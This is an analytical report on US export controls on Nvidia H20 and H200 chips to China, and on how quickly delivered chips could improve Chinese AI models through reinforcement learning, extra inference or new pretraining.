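A lab that already runs its model on H20s can benefit from the new chips almost as soon as they have power and network connections. It copies the model to them and sends them some of its users' requests. To improve answers instead of serving more requests, it can raise the limits on reasoning or offer longer agent runs.

A laboratory new to H20s would at first generate tokens much more slowly. LMSYS describes months of detailed engineering on a single system, including new ways to split the model across chips and to store its weights in fewer bits. With prompts of about 4,000 tokens, software changes raised output 2.2 times, from 320 to 703 tokens per second per chip. With a million tokens of context, the first version of the software could handle only one request per chip and generated 27 tokens per second. The final version handled four and generated 177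 tokens per second, more than six times as many.

By 2026, this was probably a small obstacle for large Chinese companies. IFP estimated that China already had about a million H20s in April 2025, and Ant Group and others have published much of the necessary software. A new model design can still require new work.

Using new chips to improve answers takes more preparation than using them to serve more users. Long agent runs need software that summarises earlier work when it no longer fits in the model's context, as McFadyen and colleagues found in their tests. Making many attempts at one problem requires a checker to choose among them, which is hard to supply for most office work. Even then, some gains take time to appear, because an agent may need many hours to finish a long task.

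The gain also lasts only while the chips do this work. If the laboratory moves them to RL, its users go back to shorter reasoning or longer queues. By contrast, an RL run needs the chips only until it ends, and the laboratory keeps the improved weights afterward.

Ord's *How well does RL scale* compares how much compute inference and RL need for the same gain. On reasoning benchmarks, 100 times as much inference commonly raises a score from 20% to 80%. From OpenAI's charts for o1, Ord estimates that the same gain from RL would take twice as many orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI argues that the returns to RL might be higher. Ord's comparison also leaves out how often people use the model. Extra inference uses more compute on every question, so RL becomes relatively more efficient as the number of questions grows.

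Many of the gains from RL also depend on using more compute for inference. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) compares Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with an earlier model that was probably its starting point. On three benchmarks, longer reasoning accounted for 63 to 92% of the improvement. On one mathematics test, the reasoning was up to 30 times as long. If a laboratory used all its new chips for RL, it might get a better model but lack the compute to run it with long reasoning for most users.

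## Which chips have export rules let through, and do the rules overlook reinforcement learning?

Nvidia designed the H20 after the United States stopped sales of the H800 in October 2023, and for more than a year it could sell the new chip in China without a licence. Somala cites an estimate that Nvidia produced over a million H20s in 2024, most of which probably went to China. By early April 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had at least $16 billion worth of H20s on order. IFP estimates that this amounts to 1.3 million chips, assuming a price of about $12,000 each.

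Later that month, Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a licence to export H20s to China. The US government had relied on an older rule about supercomputers, without lowering the performance limits that Nvidia had designed the chip to meet. The Trump administration reversed course in July, but the Chinese government then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, Leicht mentions official warnings against the H20 and a ban on another Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 6000D.

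In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), McGuire calls China's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. The United States did approve a much faster chip, the H200, in December 2025. But Beijing then restricted imports of the H200 too, so it probably also wanted to protect demand for Chinese chips.

### Approvals and deliveries of the H200

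A lab can use the H200 for pretraining or as the trainer in an RL run, as well as for inference. It has the same processing power as the H100. Compared with the H20, it has more than six times the processing power and 20% more memory bandwidth.

Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in exchange for 25% of the revenue, and in January 2026 the US government began to consider licence applications individually. By May it had licensed about ten companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Each purchase also needed approval from China's National Development and Reform Commission, which approved almost none. In July, a US commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

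ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in August, the first sizeable deliveries, according to a Financial Times report that Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) summarises. Their US licences allowed up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted them to keep the chips outside the mainland. They could send chips to Hong Kong, but power is scarce there.

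Even 10,000 H200s are useful. If they trained as fast as H800s and were all in one cluster, they could repeat DeepSeek-V3's pretraining in about 12 days. They could also handle the training in an RL run while older H20s generated the rollouts. Based on Yan and colleagues' figures for small models, 10,000 H200s could train on rollouts as fast as about 39,000 H20s generated them, and China already had about a million H20s.

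Sales grew after August. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. At an assumed price of $20,000 to $30,000 per H200, this would be 80,000 to 120,000 chips, though some may have gone to Hong Kong and some of the money may have paid for other server parts. The sales were only about 2% of the $107.6 billion Nvidia earned from data centres that quarter.

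On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Kress didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter includes no such sales, but its August forecast also left out data-centre sales to China, according to *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026), and $2.4 billion of sales followed. In August, Nvidia reportedly had about 500,000 H200s in stock, built mostly for Chinese customers. If both governments agreed, shipments could probably resume quickly.

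### What the chip limits measure

The main limits use two numbers. One is total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works with. The H20 does 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit values, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. It does twice as many on 8-bit values, which gives the same TPP.

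Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density limit, a manufacturer could sell small, efficient chips that each stay under the TPP limit, and a buyer could combine many of them.

| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 15,832 |
| Performance density | 2.9 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 4.0 | 3.4 | 4.8 |

Under the October 2023 rule, a data-centre chip needs a licence for China if it meets any of these conditions:

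- TPP of at least 4,800
- TPP of at least 2,400 and density of at least 1.6
- TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 3.2

The H20 falls 1.3% short of the TPP threshold in the second condition and about 9% short of the density threshold in the third. Neither calculation includes memory bandwidth.

In January 2026, the rules began using memory bandwidth to help determine which restricted chips the government might approve. A chip qualifies for individual review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6.5 TB/s. The H200 meets both conditions. These limits don't affect whether a chip like the H20 needs a licence.

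### The supercomputer rule

A chip below these limits can still need a licence if the buyer will use it in a supercomputer in China. The rule defines a supercomputer as a system that can do 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second, or 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,200 cubic metres).

The rule depends on what the seller knows about the buyer's plans. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so the seller doesn't need to be certain. Under government guidance, sellers must also investigate warning signs and must not avoid learning about the buyer's plans.

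IFP calculates that about 2,700 H20s would reach the 32-bit limit and take up about 15,300 cubic feet, including aisles. The calculation uses the H20's speed of 74 trillion operations per second in TF32, a format that gives up some precision for speed. At the chip's ordinary 32-bit speed of 44 trillion, reaching the limit would take about 4,500 chips.

By IFP's count, the three companies would have had to spread their 2025 order over nearly 500 separate clusters to comply. IFP also argues that Tencent had probably broken the rule already, because pretraining its Hunyuan-Large model with fewer than 2,700 H20s would have taken four to nine months. But the Tencent instructions that mention H20s cover only fine-tuning, which needs far fewer chips, so this evidence is fairly weak.

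The size of the order is better evidence, but less convincing for RL than for pretraining. IFP assumes that companies would build large clusters because these train models more efficiently. Chips that generate rollouts don't need to be in a large cluster, so the laboratory with 30,000 H20s could put 2,500 at each of 12 sites and lose little generation speed.

The supercomputer rule could still limit the trainer. If the laboratory had no stronger chips, it would need about 21,000 of its H20s for training, and a single cluster of that size would far exceed the limit. The rule is therefore a much bigger obstacle for a laboratory with only H20s than for one that already has H800s.

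### Renting chips in other countries

Before November 2026, Chinese companies could rent restricted chips in foreign data centres even though they couldn't buy them. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for restricted chips in any data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the existing limits.

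Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million. About 760 H200s, or 95 eight-chip servers, would reach it. Data centres that already provide more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excludes US-headquartered companies.

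The new threshold applies to the combined total of "linked data centers", which share work over a network. A Chinese laboratory therefore probably couldn't stay under it by generating rollouts at several small foreign sites, as it could under the supercomputer rule. But the new rule covers only chips above the main performance limits, which leaves out the H20. This may not matter much, because Nvidia made the H20 for China and few are likely to be elsewhere.

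### Is the H20 really 20% faster than an H100?

IFP, citing a November 2023 SemiAnalysis article, says that the H20 is 20% faster than the banned H100 at inference. Somala writes that the H20 generates 20% more tokens per second than the H100 at its peak, and takes 25% less time per token when it handles few requests at once.

The 20% is close to the H20's advantage in memory bandwidth, as expected when a chip spends nearly all its time reading from memory, for example during long rollouts with a model that uses grouped-query attention. The figure doesn't include prefill.

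In the tests of complete workloads described earlier, the H20 never reached this figure. It ran at 18% to 95% of the speed of an H800, which has the same processing power and memory bandwidth as the H100. With DeepSeek's models, it took three or four H20s to replace one H100.

Somala accepts that DeepSeek's compressed cache makes short and medium tasks depend more on processing power, but expects memory to still limit long ones. This is doubtful for the H20, because its processing power limits DeepSeek-V3's attention at any task length.

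However, the case for restricting the H20 doesn't depend on the 20%. Even if an H20 generates tokens a third as fast as an H100, the 1.3 million H20s on order in 2025 would have matched about 430,000 H100s at that task. In processing power, the order was equal to about 200,000 H100s, roughly the size of xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis, then the world's largest. IFP calls the order more than six times the size of Colossus, but it counts each H20 as one H100.

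### The case for restricting inference chips

IFP and Somala argue that limits designed with pretraining in mind let through chips that can improve frontier models through RL and heavier inference.

IFP proposes two ways to close this gap. The first would restrict data-centre chips packaged with high-bandwidth memory that the United States already restricts when it is sold separately. The second would add a memory bandwidth limit to the main limits on TPP and density. The first is simpler because the thresholds already exist, while the second would be easier to update.

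Either change could cover the H20, but Li and colleagues found that chips with much less memory bandwidth can also generate rollouts cheaply. If the United States limited bandwidth per chip, Nvidia could design another chip just below the limit, as it did with the H20, and laboratories could buy more of them. RL would become more expensive but remain possible. The first proposal would also leave out workstation cards such as the RTX Pro 6000D, which use a different type of memory.

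Somala argues for acting early because companies stockpile chips before export controls begin and keep using them afterward, so the controls take one to two years to have their full effect. The delay is longer for inference. According to Somala, a chip one generation old might still deliver 60 to 70% of the current generation's inference performance. H20s that reached China in 2024 could therefore still be generating rollouts years later.

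IFP also argues that because Nvidia could sell every chip it produced in 2025, making H20s left it with less manufacturing capacity for American customers. This argument applies to any chip sold to China, whether or not the buyer uses it for RL.

A rule that targeted RL itself would be very hard to enforce, because a chip does almost the same work when it generates a rollout as when it answers a user. IFP recommends tracking exported chips by measuring how long signals take to reach them, which would show what country a chip is in but not what it is doing. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, by the US think tank IAPS, concludes that exporters can't feasibly monitor how buyers in China use chips.

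### The case for selling

Nvidia argues that the United States loses by leaving the Chinese market to competitors. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, called this "a disservice to our country" in an interview quoted by Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang also told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero.

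McGuire replies that Huawei is not close to replacing Nvidia. Even with generous assumptions about Huawei's production, McGuire expects its chips to provide about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures are based on processing power, so they probably understate how useful Huawei's chips are for rollouts. The Huawei chip in Li and colleagues' tests had a third of the H800's processing power but more than half of its memory bandwidth. Adjusting for this might double these percentages, but they would still be small.

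Leicht gives a fuller argument for selling H20s, though without fully endorsing it. Until 2025, US policy aimed to stop China from building frontier models, but not to slow its economy. China's AI strategy relies on using models throughout the economy, which takes a lot of inference. Banning inference chips would therefore look like an attack on Chinese growth, and China might respond with sabotage, limits on rare materials or faster plans to take Taiwan. If the United States is already winning, it has little reason to take that risk.

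Leicht adds that selling Nvidia chips would slow the development of a Chinese alternative, because Chinese companies would have less reason to adapt their models and software to Huawei's chips. China will probably make enough inference chips of its own eventually, so H20 sales would increase its supply for only a few years.

This argument relies partly on the view that H20s are for deployment, not development. Leicht acknowledges that they allow large improvements through RL, but argues that a country with only H20s couldn't build a competitive frontier model. That is probably true, but the companies that ordered H20s in 2025 already had base models and some stronger chips. They could use H20s to generate rollouts, or to serve users, which would free H800s for training.

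Leicht considers this second use under the name "total compute", the idea that any extra chips help development by freeing up other chips. Leicht replies that China would still see a limit on all computing power as an attempt to hold back economic growth, even if the United States only wanted to slow frontier models. Leicht also considers letting Chinese companies rent H20s abroad instead of buying them, but doubts this would satisfy a government that fears losing access overnight.

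China has discouraged companies from buying H20s, which is some evidence against the argument, because a government that saw these imports as essential to its economy would be unlikely to do that. Leicht's explanation is that repeated changes in US policy had already damaged China's trust in the supply. China might also tolerate a shortage it chose but retaliate against one the United States imposed.

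The objection Leicht takes most seriously is that each H20 China imports could free a Huawei chip for sale to another country, where it would compete with American products. This objection has little to do with RL.

### How much would larger H200 sales add?

The best-known estimates of the effect of H200 sales assume far more chips than China has received.

| | Number of H200s |
|---|---|
| Reported deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent by August 2026 | About 20,000 |
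| Implied by Nvidia's sales from late July to 25 October | 80,000 to 120,000 |
| Maximum under the January 2026 rule, as estimated by IAPS | 890,000 |
| Assumed exports in 2026 in McGuire's CFR estimate | 3 million |

IAPS bases its maximum of 890,000 chips on a rule that limits exports to China to half of sales in the United States. If China received that many, its total processing power would be more than 250% higher than IAPS otherwise expects for 2026. If the effect is proportional, 80,000 to 120,000 chips would add roughly 22 to 34%.

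McGuire estimates that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029. If four companies split the chips equally, each would get 750,000, enough for a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest operating when McGuire wrote. The sales in the quarter to October were about 3 to 4% of the 3 million.

These smaller quantities could still matter to a single company. IAPS calculates that 100,000 H200s could in theory let DeepSeek serve more than 800 million users a month. Matching xAI's newer cluster, Colossus 2, as it stood in March 2026 would take 280,000 H200s, more than twice as many as Nvidia probably sold to all of China that quarter.

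The value of H200s for RL depends on which chips the buyer already has. 100,000 H200s match about 670,000 H20s in processing power but only 120,000 in memory bandwidth. A company with many H20s and few strong chips would gain most by using the H200s as trainers.

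## What delays remain between delivery and a better model?

A delivered chip can't be used until it is in a building with enough electricity. Engineers then have to install it, test it, and get the laboratory's software running on it. RL also needs working environments and a supply of tasks. The training run takes days or weeks, and the laboratory tests the new model before releasing it.

### Buildings and power

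Beijing wanted companies to keep H200s in Hong Kong. The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips*, which relays a Financial Times report from August 2026, says that the city had too few suitable data centres and that a power shortage was delaying new ones.

In November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. Its sources blame Beijing's refusal to approve large imports and don't mention power. Both explanations are probably right, since the import rules kept the chips out of the mainland and the power shortage made them hard to use in Hong Kong. Demand was strong, since the price of an eight-chip H200 server on the mainland had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan.

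Nvidia rates its eight-chip H200 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 600,000 chips would need about 765 megawatts before cooling. The laboratory with 30,000 H20s would need 12 megawatts for the chips alone, at Nvidia's rating of 400 watts each, and probably about twice that with cooling and the rest of the servers.

Pretraining uses as much electricity per chip as RL but needs it all in one place. The laboratory could run rollouts on 2 megawatts at each of 12 existing sites, which is usually easier to find than 24 megawatts at one site. If none of its sites has spare power, RL has to wait as long as pretraining.

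### Installation and testing

Nvidia announced in October 2024 that xAI had built its Colossus cluster, which then had 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Training began 19 days after the first rack of servers arrived. Nvidia said systems of this size usually take many months or years to build, so 19 days is close to the best case for a very large cluster whose building and power are ready.

A laboratory can start using rollout chips before it has installed them all, whereas a pretraining cluster also needs testing as a whole.

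Once the run starts, a fault in a rollout chip is also less disruptive than one in a training chip. Gao and colleagues' system restarts a failed rollout chip. If the chip keeps failing, the system removes it and other chips continue its unfinished rollouts. When a training chip fails, the trainer has to go back to its last saved copy of the weights. RL therefore shortens the installation delay for most of a delivery, but not for chips that join the trainer.

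### Software

Large Chinese companies already have software for H20s, but a different kind of chip can require much more software work. Beijing's policy may make that work necessary. AsiaOne cites a July report that officials would allow limited purchases of H200s for training but wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference. A laboratory that followed this policy would probably generate its rollouts on Chinese chips, such as Huawei's Ascend series.

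*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes the work of adapting DeepSeek's V4 models to Huawei's Ascend 910C. With openly available training software, the 1.6-trillion-weight V4-Pro used only 11.67% of the chips' peak processing power. The engineers found several causes:

- Communication between chips took up 52% of the running time.
- DeepSeek's sparse attention, which reads only selected parts of the earlier text, took about a quarter of the remaining time. It mostly moved data while the calculating units sat idle.
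- Each training step launched more than 200,000 small programs, or kernels. More than half of them finished in under 20 millionths of a second, so the overhead of launching them mattered.

The engineers split the model across the chips differently, merged many of the small kernels, and had an AI agent rewrite some of the slowest ones. One merged operation became 8.9 times as fast, while the sparse attention kernels improved by only 9 to 24%. Together, the changes raised utilisation to 34.22%.

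A job that takes 30 days at 34% utilisation would take 88 days at 11.67%. The laboratory could therefore spend up to 58 days improving the software before starting the job and still finish no later than if it had started immediately. In practice, it would probably start with the slow software and improve it during the run.

The Shenzhen team used its system for further pretraining and for fine-tuning on worked examples, and listed RL on agent tasks as future work. Its result suggests that Ascend chips can train a very large model. RL would also need fast software for generating rollouts, a way to send new weights to that software, and a check that the training and generating software calculate nearly the same probabilities.

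Chinese chips are most ready for the part of RL that generates rollouts. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reports that companies widely use them for inference, but that none of China's top models was known to have been pretrained on them as of June. A delivery of Chinese chips could therefore contribute to RL well before it could support a frontier pretraining run. Getting good performance might still take months of work, as it did for LMSYS with DeepSeek's model on H20s.

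Adding chips to an existing run also changes the best way to divide the work. In Alibaba's run on more than 3,000 chips, engineers made the first 25 steps 1.66 times as fast by changing the ratio of training chips to generating chips and tuning how the system reused its caches.

### Sandboxes, scoring and tasks

Agent training needs many ordinary processors as well as AI chips. For each attempt at a software task, the system downloads an image, which contains the program and everything it needs to run, and starts it in a container separate from other attempts. The model's commands and the tests run inside that container.

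Gao and colleagues run hundreds to thousands of containers at once, using one CPU cluster for software-engineering tasks and another for the other environments. If each of the laboratory's 30,000 H20s handled ten agent rollouts at a time, the laboratory would need 300,000 containers. At two CPU cores each, these would require about 4,700 servers with 128 cores apiece. The real number might be much lower, because containers could share cores while the model is writing and the H20 servers have some CPUs of their own. But a laboratory that ordered only AI chips could easily be short of CPUs.

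Gao and colleagues measured where the time goes when 32 H800s train a model with 8 billion weights on software-engineering tasks. The average step took 366 seconds.

| Part of the step | Share | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Generating text | 54% | 198 |
| Training | 23% | 84 |
| Starting environments | 15% | 55 |
| Everything else | 8% | 29 |

New rollout chips speed up only generation, the first row. Doubling its speed would shorten the step by 27%, to 267 seconds. Even if generation took no time, the step would take 168 seconds unless the laboratory ran some of the other parts at the same time.

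When environments failed, the average step rose to 513 seconds, and starting environments took 78% of the rollout time. The usual causes were many containers downloading images at once and competition for processors and disks. Adding AI chips would make this worse if it meant starting more containers on the same network.

These failures affected about one step in ten, so they would add only about 4% to the length of a run on average. After Alibaba's engineers stored copies of the images close to the processors, more than 99.99% of environments started successfully, nearly all in under a minute. The system can also start more attempts than it needs and stop the slowest ones when it has enough, which made rollouts on mathematics tasks up to 1.62 times as fast. A laboratory that has already done this work can expand fairly quickly, but one new to agent training has to find and fix such problems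 first.

Scoring can also hold up a run. When a second model grades the attempts, the lab has to decide where to run that model. Gao and colleagues compared four H800 chips reserved for grading with an on-demand service shared by many jobs. The reserved chips were busy only 6% of the time. Moving the grading to the service freed those four chips to generate rollouts, which cut the rollout time per step from 158 to 77 seconds.

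The supply of tasks is harder to increase with hardware. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped any problem that their model had solved in at least 90% of attempts, because it no longer taught the model much. This raised the final score but also means that a model uses up its tasks as it improves. At their usual batch size of 48 problems, 7,400 updates would go through their collection of about 52,000 problems roughly seven times. Mathematics problems are easy to store and check, but a new software task needs a program that runs and tests that reject wrong answers.

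A laboratory can have models write new training material but still has to check it. The Shenzhen team fine-tuned a smaller V4 model on examples the model had generated, to teach it operations research, the mathematics of scheduling and resource allocation. On one test, the model scored 63.3% before fine-tuning, 62.7% after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, and 58.7% after fine-tuning on 50,000. When the team cleaned the 10,000 examples and added short reasoning steps, the score was 64.2%. The team used worked examples rather than RL tasks, but RL tasks with faulty tests would probably cause similar problems.

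Pretraining avoids nearly all of this. Its data also takes work to prepare, but pretraining doesn't need thousands of programs to run correctly while the model trains.

### Why can't more chips keep shortening a run?

RL consists of many small updates, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. Rollouts from outdated weights are of limited use, so a lab can't generate the rollouts for the thousandth update on the first day, however many chips it has.

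Khatri and colleagues' longest run took 7,400 updates on mathematics problems. If it used their typical 80 chips, its 100,000 GPU-hours would have taken 52 days, or about ten minutes per update. At 366 seconds each, the same number of updates would take 31 days, but that time comes from software tasks on 32 older H800s that did one job at a time.

Update times vary widely. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in 2025 that its R1-Zero run took 10,400 updates and 198 hours on 512 H800s, or about 68 seconds per update. In Alibaba's large run, the longest update took 1.5 hours.

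| Time per update | Where it comes from | Time for 7,400 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 68 seconds | R1-Zero, reasoning without long agent tasks | 6 days |
| 366 seconds | Software tasks, 8-billion-weight model | 31 days |
| 513 seconds | The same tasks with environment failures | 44 days |
| 1.5 hours | Alibaba's longest update | 15 months |

The last row is a worst case, but it suggests that a lab training a large model on long tasks may have time for only hundreds of updates a month.

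New chips can still shorten such a run a great deal at first. If the 32 H800s in the software example only trained, while newly delivered H20s generated the next rollouts, each update could take as little as 84 seconds. At that rate, 7,400 updates would take about a week instead of a month. Generating rollouts fast enough to keep up would take the equivalent of 75 H800s, or roughly 110 to 420 H20s at the speeds Gao and colleagues measured on other tasks.

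A faster trainer would help only until the rollouts became too slow to keep up. The median rollout in the Beam run took 12 minutes. Under *ROLLART*'s staleness limit of one update, a rollout of that length would always be discarded if updates were less than six minutes apart, and could be discarded unless they were at least 12 minutes apart. A looser limit would allow somewhat faster updates.

The slowest rollouts are much longer than the typical one. In every step of Alibaba's run, the longest response was more than five times the average length, and the task with the most turns had more than 40 times the average number. More chips don't make a program's tests finish sooner, and they barely speed up a single long rollout. The trainer can use other rollouts while it waits, but a lab that always discarded the slow ones would stop training its model on the longest tasks.

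### Larger batches and separate runs

A laboratory can also use extra chips to generate more rollouts for each update. This makes the update more reliable because random differences between rollouts partly cancel out. Using four times as many rollouts halves the noise in the update. The model may then need fewer updates, or the laboratory may be able to make each update larger safely.

Larger batches help less once the estimate of the best direction for updating the model has little noise. Even a perfect estimate applies only to the current model, and the best direction changes as the model learns. Quadrupling the batch size therefore doesn't usually cut the number of updates needed to a quarter.

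Khatri and colleagues found that smaller batches led to a lower ceiling. Scores on outside tests also stopped improving early, even while scores on problems like the training ones kept rising. At moderate batch sizes, using the extra rollouts for more problems worked about as well as using them for more attempts at each problem. Larger batches would therefore improve the final model more than shorten the run.

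The laboratory could also train separate copies of the model on different skills at the same time, as DeepSeek did for V4. With 30,000 H20s, it might do ten runs on 3,000 chips each, covering mathematics, coding and other fields. All ten could finish in about the time one takes, if each had a large enough trainer.

Separate runs don't speed up progress on any one skill, and the laboratory then needs another training stage to combine the results into a single model. Skills that depend on each other, such as planning a long project and writing its code, may also be hard to train separately.

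Narrow training can damage other abilities too. When the Shenzhen team gave a model further pretraining on operations research alone, its scores on general tests fell by 10 to 15 points, and the model did no better at operations research than one trained on a mixture. Khatri and colleagues avoided separate runs by training one model on mathematics and code together, and it improved steadily at both. But a combined run is a single sequence of updates, so it can't use extra chips to train on the two subjects in parallel.

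### Evaluation before release

Some testing happens during the run. Khatri and colleagues tested their model every 100 updates, which would increase the number of rollouts by about a fifth at their usual batch size. H20s suit this work, and training doesn't have to stop for it.

Testing before release takes longer and varies more. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that safety testers had six months with OpenAI's GPT-4 before its 2023 release, but that some had less than a week with o3. Companies can evidently make this delay very short if they choose, so it depends more on policy and competition than on chips.

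An old model that has had more RL needs the same tests as a newly pretrained one. RL can save some testing time because the laboratory can compare results with those of the previous version, but it still has to test abilities that it didn't train. The Shenzhen team's specialised version of the smaller V4 model gained 11 points on operations research but lost almost two points on each of two other tests, one of general knowledge and one of mathematics. Changes of that size are easy to miss without a broad set of tests.

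A company can use the new model internally before these tests are finished, so its programmers and researchers might benefit weeks before outsiders do.

### How long does pretraining take?

The published cases suggest that pretraining runs usually last longer than RL runs, though the range for RL is wide.

| Run | Chips | Length |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, RL | 512 H800s | 8 days |
| Alibaba's model for Qoder, RL | More than 3,000 | About a week |
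| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining | 2,048 H800s | Just under two months |
| Llama 3 405B, pretraining | 16,384 H100s | At least 54 days |

Pretraining is also a sequence of updates, but they are a few seconds apart instead of minutes apart as in reinforcement learning. The trainer never waits for a model to finish writing or for a program to start. More chips can therefore shorten a pretraining run more predictably than a reinforcement learning run, as long as they are in the same cluster.

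If the laboratory put all 30,000 H20s in one cluster, and each trained at 11% of an H800's speed, the cluster would train as fast as about 3,300 H800s. Repeating V3's training on it would take five weeks, which is no longer than some RL runs. A model that needed ten times as much compute would take almost a year. Both estimates are optimistic because H20s lose efficiency in large training clusters.

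Even at xAI's speed, a new site would take about four months to build. A two-month pretraining run would then put a better model at least six months away, plus the time for RL and testing. A laboratory that already had spare power, a suitable trainer and working environments could instead use the chips for RL and improve its current model within one or two months of delivery. If it lacked power for the chips, both plans would be delayed about equally.

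## How abruptly would a chip delivery show up in model capability?

Even if RL improves a model within a month or two of a delivery, outsiders might not notice, because Chinese laboratories release better models every few months anyway. To tell whether the chips caused a sudden change, outsiders would have to compare the improvement with what they expected without the delivery.

Abruptness can be defined as the gain in capability over a set period, minus the gain that the existing trend would have produced:

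abruptness = S(t + w) − S(t) − g × w

Abruptness is the number of points a model gains on a test in a given period after a delivery, minus the number it would usually gain in that time. If a model usually gains 2 points a month but gains 11 in the two months after a delivery, the abruptness is 11 − 4 = 7 points, or three and a half months of ordinary progress.

How abrupt the change looks depends on the period over which capability is measured. Almost no delivery has an effect in its first week, and over five years the effect of a single delivery can't be distinguished from the overall trend. The choice of test also matters. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1-Zero model on mathematics problems, grouped by difficulty. During RL, accuracy on the hardest problems rose from about 55% to 90%. Accuracy on the easiest problems soon reached 90 to 95% and stayed there, so a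 test made up of easy problems would not have shown most of the improvement.

A chip delivery can also let a developer run more copies of a model at once and serve more people, without making the model more capable. DeepSeek expected this when it released V4 in April 2026. In a footnote to the announcement, quoted in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, the company said that a shortage of high-end chips limited V4-Pro's serving capacity. It expected to cut the price substantially once Huawei shipped its Ascend 950 systems in volume later that year.

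### A delivery of 100,000 H20s

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 H800s, a finished base model and a working RL system. It uses all the H800s for RL and serves its users on 10,000 H20s it bought earlier. It then receives 100,000 more H20s and has the roughly 80 megawatts they need.

Based on Yan and colleagues' tests, about 39,000 of the new H20s can take over all the rollouts, which raises RL throughput to as much as 4.7 times its old level. The other 61,000 can serve users or run agents.

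The dates in this table are assumptions, counted from the day the chips are installed and have power.

| Time | What the laboratory does | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 weeks | Serves users and runs agents on all the new chips | Up to 11 times as many copies |
| 1 to 3 months | Moves 39,000 H20s to rollouts and releases a model with more RL | A more capable model and 7 times as many copies |
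| 6 to 12 months | Releases a new base model after RL and testing | Probably a larger gain in ability |

The number of copies changes first and by the largest factor. At the slowest of Ant Group's service levels, the laboratory could generate about 240,000 responses at once before the delivery and 1.7 million after assigning 39,000 chips to RL.

If the number of users stayed the same, the laboratory could instead use seven times as many tokens on each question. McFadyen and colleagues' tests suggest that this would help a lot with advanced mathematics and hardly at all with medical questions. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the problems with one attempt at each, and 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers. For such problems, more inference might produce as large a jump as months of extra RL, and sooner.

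The gain from extra RL depends on where the model is on its learning curve. Suppose RL can raise the model's score on a test from 40% to 80%, and the laboratory has spent four months getting halfway, to 60%. On a curve with a steepness of 1, two more months at the old speed would bring the score to 64%, while two months at 4.7 times that speed would bring it to 71%.

The abruptness is then about 7 points. The old chips would have needed more than nine months to reach 71%, because progress slows as the model gets closer to its ceiling. An outsider who assumed a steady 2 points a month would estimate that the laboratory was three and a half months ahead of its trend, when it was more than seven months ahead.

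A score of 71% after two months is probably optimistic. Each RL update builds on the one before, so the lab would have to use some of the extra compute for larger batches instead of faster updates. The 4.7 figure also comes from a small model and short tasks.

The new base model takes longest because the H800s have to do the pretraining, and they can't be RL trainers at the same time. With about 8,300 H20s generating rollouts, the laboratory needs only about 2,100 H800s as trainers to keep RL going at its old speed. That frees 7,900 H800s, which can do the pretraining if they are all in one cluster. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, V3's main pretraining stage took 2.664 million H800-hours. A run ten times as large would take the freed chips about four and a half months, followed by RL and testing.

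The laboratory therefore has to choose between a quick gain and a larger one later. If it uses all its H800s for RL, it gets the 71% model soon but delays the new base model. If it uses most of them for pretraining, its current model keeps improving at about the old rate, and at first the delivery mainly lets it run more copies of that model.

### When would the jump be smaller?

Changing one assumption at a time gives these scores after two months:

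| Case | Without the delivery | With the delivery | Abruptness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 64.0% | 70.8% | 6.8 points |
| RL already near its ceiling | 76.5% | 77.0% | 0.5 points |
| Weak base model | 32.0% | 35.4% | 3.4 points |
| Ten monthly instalments | 64.0% | 67.5% | 3.5 points |
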